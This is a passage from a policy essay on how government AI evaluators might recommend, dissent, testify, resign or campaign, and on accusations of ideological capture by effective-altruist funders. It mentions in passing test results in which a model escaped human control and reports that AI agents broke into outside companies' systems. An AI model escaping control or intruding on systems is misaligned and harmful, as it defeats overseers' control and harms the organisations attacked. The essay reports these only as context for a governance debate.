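Technical experts are not elected, and how much delay to accept for how much safety is a question of values. This is a strong objection to letting experts make the decision, but it has less force when they only recommend a measure, because the minister can still refuse. Campaigning falls somewhere in between, since it leaves the decision with politicians but uses the expert's scientific standing to make one option harder to reject.

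Some of the scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed worried about abusing their authority by speaking outside their field to people who can't tell where the expertise ends. Saying "I'm speaking as a citizen" didn't help much, since journalists interview scientists because they are scientists. An evaluator knows how the model escaped, but probably not how long a licensing office would take or how China would respond. The interviewees couldn't say exactly where expertise stops. Some thought a scientist could discuss neighbouring subjects, but should say so if they hold a minority view there.

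Experts who advocate can also lose access to officials. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, is one of the strongest proponents of advocacy. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he concedes that officials invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious organisation, and that pure advocacy groups can get only so far in international institutions. He answers that mature policy fields have separate voices inside and outside those institutions. That works for a movement, but each expert still has to choose between the two roles.

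An expert's reputation among other scientists matters too. Many of the younger climate scientists wanted to do more advocacy, but some were postponing it until they were known for sound work. If AI evaluators do the same, those who argue in public will mostly be senior or former evaluators.

The most serious drawback of campaigning may be that it weakens the evaluator's next warning. As an invented example, suppose a minister would have a 40% chance of acting on that warning, but only a 20% chance if the evaluator had already campaigned over a danger that turned out to be harmless. If the evaluator thinks there is an even chance of being wrong this time, campaigning now lowers the chance of action later by 10 percentage points. When the two dangers are equally bad, the campaign is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of useful action now by more than 10 points. One more public voice among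 hundreds will rarely do that, though a private recommendation might. An evaluator who expects no second chance would ignore the later loss.

An expert can lose standing without being wrong. A comment on Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), an essay on political strategy, recalls the American scientists who argued for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. Equally qualified scientists disputed whether a ban was feasible or worth having. The dispute weakened the eventual treaty, which still allowed tests underground, and damaged the scientists' image as objective experts.

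### The dispute over candour

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about how much of their fear to reveal. In a 2023 post, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused colleagues of lying. They wrote that many people privately thought work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas, should stop. In public, they said, the same people promoted "responsible scaling policies", under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve. As a result, they wrote, outsiders kept telling them that hardly anyone in the field wanted a halt. They considered it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people.

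One commenter replied that this isn't what most people mean by lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't deny wanting $20. Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum copy of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, said they did answer honestly. They said they often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Both sides had interests at stake, since Leahy and Alfour were campaigning for a halt and the people they criticised had relationships with companies and politicians to protect.

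Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more practical argument for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners take a belief less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official said he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

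Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend who helped draft the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

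Soares's newer evidence is the response to a blunt book he co-wrote. He and his co-author approached seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private wouldn't do so publicly. He was promoting the book and asked readers to order it. His friend also pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

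ControlAI has tried bluntness on a larger scale. British MPs and their staff who saw its draft statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, lgonza reports, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About half of those who met ControlAI and were not already supporters went on to sign. The campaign took around three full-time staff. García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest, and that recruitment sped up after 40 or 50 because supporters introduced their colleagues.

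This is good evidence that the MPs and staff were wrong about the word, but weaker evidence that bluntness changes policy. The statement mentions extinction only when reporting what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said, and such a report is easier to sign than a prediction. Nobody gave a comparable group of parliamentarians a milder briefing. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to back a bill banning superintelligence, but the government said this wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drawn up the bill, and such private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

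Technical people can do this work. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes leaving a job as a senior safety scientist to lead ControlAI's work in Canada. He has briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers, and over 40 now publicly support ControlAI's statement there.

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, thinks far more people should move into advocacy. In 2025 he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate, and called the ratio backwards. Segerie would like it to be one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. Both men have led organisations that would benefit, and Segerie tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. Which group is too small depends on whether one more advocate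 would achieve more than one more researcher, and the ratio alone doesn't show that.

Segerie thinks so because, in his experience, most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter who had an AI model read the submissions found that about 7% raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but still found explicit mentions of extinction or human disempowerment in under 1% of them.

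Leicht sees a different problem. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, and they welcomed experts who explained it, along with whatever policies those experts proposed. By early 2025 politicians thought they understood it, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht advised the safety movement to save its political capital and avoid "poisoned" wins, meaning small, unpopular laws that opponents could later use against the movement. The essay isn't a fundraising appeal, but its advice to wait is hard to prove wrong. The essay is also somewhat dated, since Leicht saw little reason for politicians to make AI safety a priority, and Congress now has three serious proposals before it.

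In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests making better arguments and preparing policies for the next surge of interest. Meanwhile, she suggests looking for measures that also serve a government's other goals, such as preparations for AI-assisted cyberattacks. She insists that the overlap must be genuine. Her think tank does this kind of work, so she too is recommending something close to her own job.

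Max Winga, who works at ControlAI, advises experts to be "non-partisan" and stay out of disputes beyond their subject. He doesn't mean they should be neutral, since he wants an international ban on superintelligence. Staying out of party politics may not be enough, though. A commenter on Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argues that safety advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and that Republicans turned against the cause just because the administration adopted some of them.

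Almost everyone in this dispute recommends roughly what they already do. They may still be right, but their evidence comes mostly from campaigners, who have no position inside government to lose. A civil servant at a testing institute can learn from ControlAI's experience that politicians will listen to frightening claims, but not whether it would be wise for a civil servant to make them in public.

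### Reticence and deception

The accusation of lying is easier to assess if we separate keeping quiet from misleading people. An evaluator who withholds an opinion without giving the minister a false impression is keeping quiet. In *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the 2023 post, Alfour defines lying as anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, with exceptions such as protecting one's private life. That definition is broader than ordinary usage, but it is a good test of whether someone is being deceived.

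Suppose the evaluator privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%. Explaining the escape test without volunteering that figure is reticence. If the minister asks, "Are you worried?", the evaluator can say, "I have a view, but I'd rather give you the range of expert opinion." The minister then knows the evaluator is withholding a view and can press for it. But answering "There's no cause for alarm" would deceive the minister.

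An evaluator who would prefer a ban can honestly recommend voluntary tests as the most the government is likely to accept. But it would be deceptive to tell the minister that voluntary tests would be enough while believing they wouldn't. Similarly, an evaluator can honestly recommend a measure on cybersecurity grounds if they believe the cybersecurity case and would admit, when asked, that they are also motivated by concern about catastrophic risk.

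Segerie describes a harder case, a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk because the organisations feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then refused and sent its own version. Segerie calls the others' choice defensible. Each omission was small, but officials who read many such documents could wrongly conclude that even safety groups weren't very worried.

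An official's silence can mislead in the same way if a minister takes it to mean that all is well. The simplest remedy is for a testing institute to state publicly that its staff don't give personal opinions on policy, so that outsiders have no reason to infer anything from their silence. This doesn't excuse silence towards the minister, who employs the evaluator to give advice. García Martínez adds a useful check, which is to give every party the same message. If an evaluator would be embarrassed for two ministers to compare what they were told, the evaluator has probably misled one of them.

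### Recommending in private

Suppose the evaluator thinks the government should take the power to delay releases, but the minister leans towards keeping testing voluntary. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman wrote in 1956 about "neutral competence", the ability to do government work expertly and by objective standards rather than out of loyalty to a person or party. An official can meet that standard and still disagree with a minister. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that members of an organisation that is going wrong can use "voice", by objecting and trying to change it, or "exit", by leaving.

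It makes sense to start with the ways of arguing for a measure that are easiest to take back. An evaluator who has recommended a delay in private can still testify later. After denouncing the minister in a newspaper, the evaluator is unlikely to be asked for private advice again.

A private recommendation carries little risk, though the minister may trust the rest of the briefing slightly less or treat the evaluator's opinion as a test result. A recommendation is justified whenever the minister asks for one or is about to make a decision that depends heavily on something the evaluator knows. The evaluator should give the findings first, then the recommendation and the value judgement behind it: "I'd take the power to delay, because I would accept two months' delay to avoid a 4% risk." The minister can then disagree with that trade-off without disputing the test results.

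Explaining the reasoning behind a measure also helps. Segerie points out that a recommendation adopted without its rationale is easily dropped, since nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, moved opinions by only about 0.08 standard deviations. An adviser inside a department has an advantage because they can return to the subject as new results come in.

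### Putting a dissent in writing

If superiors drop the recommendation or soften the finding, the evaluator can write a dissent. Some agencies have a procedure for this. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews and a manager has to answer. A testing institute could easily adopt a similar procedure.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, wrote a memo warning that faulty seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The following January he and his colleagues argued against launching the Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The memo later helped investigators establish what the company had known. This example makes such warnings look more reliable than they are, because few people remember the memos about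 disasters that never happened.

A dissent can leak and look like rebellion. In 2017 about a thousand American diplomats signed one against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". In an organisation that tolerates dissent, the risk is subtler, because colleagues who expect someone to object can let the person speak and then carry on as before. Hirschman retold a story in which President Johnson greeted an aide who opposed bombing North Vietnam as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

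Dissents should therefore be rare. One is justified if the decision is serious and hard to reverse, and the official record omits the objection or misstates the evidence. Losing a policy argument isn't enough, because the minister is entitled to weigh the trade-offs differently. The dissent should also make a checkable prediction, such as "I expect the next model to escape in more than ten runs out of fifty". Segerie recommends public predictions of this kind so that those who warned early get the credit, but they also show when the person who warned was wrong.

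### Testifying to legislators

Lawful testimony gives the evidence to people who can overrule or embarrass the minister. Even British officials, who speak to committees on ministers' behalf, don't have to say anything false.

In 1989 the climate scientist James Hansen found that the White House budget office had changed his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, making his conclusions sound less certain. He told Senator Al Gore, who chaired the hearing, and the alteration became news. Hansen was defending his own account of the science, and the climate scientists in *Advocacy* regarded this as among the clearest reasons to speak out. Some said the duty to do so is strongest when a false claim falls within a scientist's own field of expertise and few others could correct it.

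Testimony is justified if legislators ask for it, or if the government is withholding or distorting a finding they need. An evaluator who testifies risks losing the minister's confidence, and one political party may quote a single sentence of the testimony for years. After Boisjoly testified to the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, colleagues and managers shunned him, and he left the company. An evaluator can reduce the political risk by giving legislators the same account of the test that the minister received, and by saying which answers are personal opinions.

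### Resigning and arguing in public

Someone who resigns can argue much more freely, though confidentiality duties usually continue. But they lose access to new models and test results, and a less worried person may get the job. Hirschman noticed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. If the most alarmed evaluators keep resigning, the institute's later reports may well be less alarming even though the models are no safer.

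An evaluator who resigns is also still exposed to the danger, because they still live in the country whose policy they opposed. Hirschman saw some value in officials who are too timid to resign, since somebody sensible may then be present when a disastrous decision comes up. James Thomson, who had served in Johnson's White House, called this reasoning the "effectiveness trap", because officials who keep quiet to save their influence for a more important argument can go on doing so indefinitely. Leahy and Alfour made much the same complaint about AI safety.

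A resignation without a public explanation may have little effect. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq was unlawful, but the government didn't release her letter until 2005. After the government dismissed David Nutt as its drugs adviser, he founded an independent committee that could publish whatever it liked but had no official role. Nobody can tell how much Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic contributed to the company heads' calls for a slowdown. Segerie encourages staff at AI companies to dissent on the record or even quit publicly. A government evaluator has less reason to do so, since the government isn't building the models and has few people who can test them.

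Resignation is clearly justified when the job requires the evaluator to deceive people. Alfour regards that as a strong signal to leave, whatever the effect on policy. In other cases, whether to resign should depend on the likely results. The evaluator should have tried internal channels first, the disputed decision should be grave and hard to reverse, and the evaluator should be able to lawfully tell the public something important that others can't or won't. Being outvoted on a question of values doesn't meet that standard, even if the evaluator is very frightened.

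People are bad at judging whether to resign in the middle of a crisis, when staying and leaving can both feel heroic. An evaluator could write down on their first day what would make them resign, such as an order to remove the escapes from a report, and give a copy to a friend who would hold them to it.

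## The charge of ideological capture

Critics may say that an evaluator would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests found, even if the evaluator chose a suitable role, followed its rules and stated a preference openly. The charge of ideological capture is that a shared belief system, working through funding or recruitment, settles an advisory body's conclusions before the evidence can. When critics accuse safety-motivated experts of this, the belief system they mean is nearly always effective altruism (EA). They use "ideological capture" for at least four accusations that need different evidence, and they often treat proof of one as proof of the others.

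### Four claims

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders shape advisers' conclusions | Advisers change their conclusions after taking the money, or a funder alters or suppresses findings | Advisers held the same views beforehand, or publish findings the funder dislikes and keep the money |
| Recruitment selects one outlook | Selectors favour a belief, or the people they choose are far more worried than equally qualified people outside | The people they choose disagree with one another about as much as other experts do |
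| Advisers conceal their aims | Documents show an aim that the advisers hid or denied | Advisers volunteer their views and funding, or give them when asked |
| Their agenda crowds out present harms, or helps large companies | Present harms get less attention as catastrophe gets more; large companies want the proposed rules and gain from them | Both kinds of harm get more attention together; the companies oppose the rules or lose by them |

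The claim that funders shape experts' views is hard to prove, because donors tend to support people who already agree with them. If a foundation pays a researcher who has feared AI since university to work in Washington, the fear came before the money. The donor may still have changed what legislators hear, by paying for experts on one side of an argument. Because that influence comes from who gets hired, the remedy is to hire from more places rather than to search for altered reports.

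None of the four claims would show that AI is safe, since people can join a movement because its beliefs are correct. But a minister should care whether advisers who agree reached their views independently. Suppose the minister thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real than if it isn't. Warnings from five independent experts would double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or 78%. If all five took their view from the same teacher, their warnings are worth about as much as one, and the odds rise only to 2 to 9, or 18%. Most groups of advisers fall somewhere in between. A test that outsiders can repeat is therefore better evidence than a warning from one more colleague.

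### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The best-known version of the charge appeared in October 2023, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed fellows with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the majority leader's three chief allies on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers. The money for the fellowships came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that this network was pushing Congress to focus on remote catastrophes and to require licences that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

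Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic himself.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", and promised to value ideological diversity and expect no particular worldview. Both statements could be sincere, but a programme that advertises an interest in catastrophic risks will attract worried applicants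 even if nobody asks about their beliefs.

Later evidence suggests the fellows are a more mixed group. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and says the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. Horizon says it has many donors with differing politics, but Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

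It is harder to show that fellows changed policy. Horizon's own profile of one fellow credits her with "supporting export controls" on advanced chips at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of such chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks also favour export controls, so a Republican senator could have reached that position unaided. Better evidence would come from comparing offices that hosted a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

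The influence may well last beyond the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who finished stayed in policy or public service. Donors would count that retention as a success, though critics would see it as entrenchment. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz's opinion that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, a problem Horizon largely exists to address.

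Politico's clearest example of an attempt to influence legislation came from RAND, a large think tank. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed several people a proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told them it wasn't a RAND report and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. A RAND spokesman said the draft wasn't final and that RAND's guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis.

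Alstott argued his case openly to the staff who read his proposal, but opponents hadn't seen it and so couldn't respond. He made his worries public that September, when he testified about them to a Senate panel.

### Staff on loan to the Biden administration

In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to list everyone working there on loan from outside bodies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a report that Moskovitz was paying AI staff at the National Security Council and two departments, and concluded that large AI companies were shaping government policy "from the inside". The report alone does not support this conclusion, because Moskovitz is a donor with an investment in one AI company, and Cruz offered no evidence that the staff took instructions from any company.

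Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the government's personnel office didn't know how often agencies used the loan programme. Without that figure, neither he nor his critics could say how common such staff were.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) gave some details of one staff loan, based on a freedom of information request. Jason Matheny, who had founded a technology think tank at Georgetown University, moved to the White House in 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from the same think tank. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank $97 million over three years and supplied almost all its funding. Buchanan later helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025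 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

Two details count against reading this as money buying a policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in government, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Anthropic's letter also came years after Buchanan's work, and a company can support a policy it did nothing to bring about. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that such ties don't show that donors dictate anyone's opinions.

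Matheny later became head of RAND, where the evidence of influence is better. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that senior RAND staff gave extensive input to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. In September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in the drafting, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

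Matheny seems to have welcomed the influence. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed the coming order. That shows the administration listened to RAND, but not that the grants changed RAND's advice.

### Paul Christiano at the US institute

In early 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported outrage at NIST over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new AI Safety Institute. Employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Some reportedly threatened to resign.

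The story relied on two anonymous sources who claimed direct knowledge but may not have worked at NIST. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reports that a month later the Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety anyway and called its appointees "the best in their fields". Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden's order had already given the institute specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for them.

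The staff's reported fear was partly reasonable. A frightened scientist is unlikely to invent a test result, but might test for escape from human control and leave other dangers untested. Kaushik's reply partly answers this concern, since the president had set some of the agenda before Christiano arrived. Publishing the tests helps with the rest of it, because a sceptic could try the same publicly known tricks that the institute used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

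Cruz also used Christiano as an example, but of officials being too close to the companies. A footnote in his July letter cites Christiano's earlier job at OpenAI and doesn't mention his beliefs. Within a few months, critics had objected to Christiano both for fearing AI too much and for being too friendly with a company that builds it.

### "Doomers" around Rishi Sunak

British press reports in 2023 described "doomers" shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Politico, reporting from Washington, went further, writing that EA-affiliated researchers focused on long-term risks now "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

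Worried people did hold important posts. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to chair the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. His case supports the claim that worried people were setting priorities, but not the claim about concealment, because he had already published his views.

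Sunak answered the general criticism in a speech that October, saying that people shouldn't be "losing sleep" over the extreme risks and that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. His government held a summit and set up a testing institute but passed no law on advanced AI, so if the doomers had captured British policy, they did not get binding rules from it.

The institute's first programme covered AI's effects on society as well as loss of control and misuse. When ministers in the next government renamed the body in 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is a clear case of a present harm being dropped from an official programme, but elected ministers made the decision, and they said they wanted more work on crime and national security.

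### Two accounts of Collin Burns's removal

Collin Burns was removed from the American testing centre in April 2026 over a different objection, though his removal is often told as part of the same story. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account, which relied on anonymous sources. Burns started as director on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday over his work for Anthropic. Some senior figures hadn't known about his appointment in advance.

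The Commerce Department gave a blander version to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided "to move in a different direction". Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The Daily Signal also withdrew an earlier line saying Burns would leave the centre, presumably because on this account he had never fully joined it.

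In both accounts, the department picked Burns and replaced him almost at once. They differ on whether he had really started the job, which may only be a matter of paperwork for someone in his first week. The department gave no reason for the change, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted the Post's explanation. Later articles, including Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, have repeated that explanation as fact, but they aren't independent evidence for it.

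If the Post's sources were right, Burns lost the job because of past work at Anthropic, rather than a belief about catastrophe. The government was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A former Anthropic engineer who thought the dangers of AI absurd might have met the same objection, while a frightened professor who had never worked in industry might not have. Recusal can deal with a conflict over a former employer, but not with a belief that affects an adviser's judgment of every model.

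Burns had apparently done what the ethics rules are meant to encourage. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country, and had received "a punch in the face" for it. He called the decision a "predictable own goal". The government needs some specialists at AI companies to make the same move, and they will have noticed how Burns was treated.

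### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration attacked effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," one of several attacks that Forlini (2026) collects in the Fortune article *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". The White House also told Michael to set up AI incident reporting, so his contempt for the movement evidently didn't extend to every risk it worries about.

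Meanwhile, a memo against EA was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the builders. The adviser also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", because some members care about the suffering of shrimp.

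The charge that there is a "pipeline" is a claim about recruitment, which evidence could support or weaken. EA's concern for shrimp welfare is irrelevant to whether an AI model escaped from a test. An official who finds EA's moral views repellent can still check that result by repeating the test.

Fortune's demographic figures are more relevant. In a 2024 survey of the EA movement, 70% were left-leaning, 69% were men and 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Members of an advisory body recruited mainly from this group would probably share some blind spots. But the survey included people who work on malaria or animal welfare, so it is weak evidence about who advises governments. If EA becomes associated with one political party, advisers linked to it could also suffer something like the large loss of credibility that partisan scientists do.

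Forlini sets these attacks beside a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so the fear extends well beyond EA. The poll doesn't establish whether the fear is justified or whether the movement's donors helped spread it. Forlini adds that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not be the cause, though, since AI agents had recently broken into outside companies' systems and several AI company heads had called for a slowdown.

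The campaign has also given people a reason to avoid the name. Amodei has insisted he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology". People had begun dropping the label well before. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay, traces this to the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety.

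Some advisers who no longer call themselves effective altruists have changed their minds, and others have presumably kept the beliefs and dropped an unpopular label. An outsider can't easily tell which. It is therefore better for a minister to ask who paid for the adviser's last three jobs, how likely the adviser thinks a catastrophe is, and which measures the adviser would like than to ask "Are you an effective altruist?" A candid answer might be: "A foundation that wants stricter AI laws paid my salary until March. I went to EA meetings for years but don't now. My views on AI are mostly the same." An adviser who answers those questions only with "I'm not an EA" is concealing something, even if the denial is true.

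### Advisers with ties to industry

Technology companies pay for advisers too, and the same four tests apply to them. Two months after the Horizon story, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme and helped raise the funds.

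The replies were much like Horizon's. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, and Senate aides said senators make their own decisions. Tim Stretton, the watchdog official who had objected to Horizon's fellows, objected to these as well and compared them to bank-funded staff on the Banking Committee. His position is at least consistent, since anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy's grants prove that Horizon's fellows are captured should say the same of Nvidia's money and the AAAS fellows. The evidence that a donor changed anyone's advice is no better in the AAAS case.

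The two networks also overlap. Horizon gave the AAAS programme $150,000, and Senators Heinrich and Rounds each had a fellow from both.

Another programme, TechCongress, has tried to avoid the problem. It takes no corporate money, and its founder, Travis Moore, is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. That criterion would exclude many experts motivated by AI safety. Moore started the programme because, as a congressional aide, he had once needed help with a technology bill and found nobody to ask except a large technology company.

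Technology executives on the president's science council have a more direct interest than any of these fellows. According to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, Sacks co-chairs the council, which must give Trump a report on AI risk, and its members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

| | Horizon fellows | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | Technology executives on the science council |
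|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Horizon, with the host office | AAAS | The president |
| Financial stake in AI rules | The main donor invested in Anthropic | Five of the donors make AI or its chips | Their own companies |
| Can an outsider see the tie? | Partly; Horizon didn't say how much came from its first donor | Partly; the companies' combined share is public | Yes, for anyone as well known as Zuckerberg |
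| Evidence that the tie changed their advice | None published | None published | None yet; the report is still to come |

The claim about concealment is weakest against Zuckerberg, since his job is well known, and the claim about money is strongest, because a finding that powerful models need slow, expensive testing could cost his company a great deal. A council report that the risks are small would not prove capture any more than an alarming report from Christiano would have. Readers should check the reasoning in both cases, and it would help if the council had a member who could publish a dissent.

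### Too close to the companies

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that effective altruists are too friendly with AI companies to restrain them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The article appeared on AI Frontiers on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) makes a related complaint, that the flotation enriched many employees who belong to the movement or sympathise with it.

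EA persuaded people that AI was dangerous, and some of them went to work at AI companies to make it safer. They became rich there and now give money to organisations that study and criticise the same companies. The worry is that these links form a loop. Two months earlier, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, had also objected to links between the company's allies and groups that warn about AI.

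The personal ties to Anthropic are real. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had reportedly reached about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer removed his personal gain, but the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Trump's allies take these ties as evidence that the movement wants to strangle the AI industry, while Williams takes them as evidence that it is unwilling to stop the industry. The ties are weak evidence for either conclusion because they fit both. The accusations could both be partly right, since a movement might want strict rules for every company and still be reluctant to support a rule that would close Anthropic.

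A more informative test would be what EA-funded advisers do when safety and Anthropic's interests conflict. In 2023, RAND's Matheny and Alstott wanted licences for advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy were publicly disagreeing with a company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested. But a single disagreement, when Anthropic was much smaller, can't rule out deference now. The draft bill Anthropic is circulating offers a newer test, since anyone can compare what EA-funded groups say about it with what they said about stronger bills.

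### Shown, plausible or unsupported

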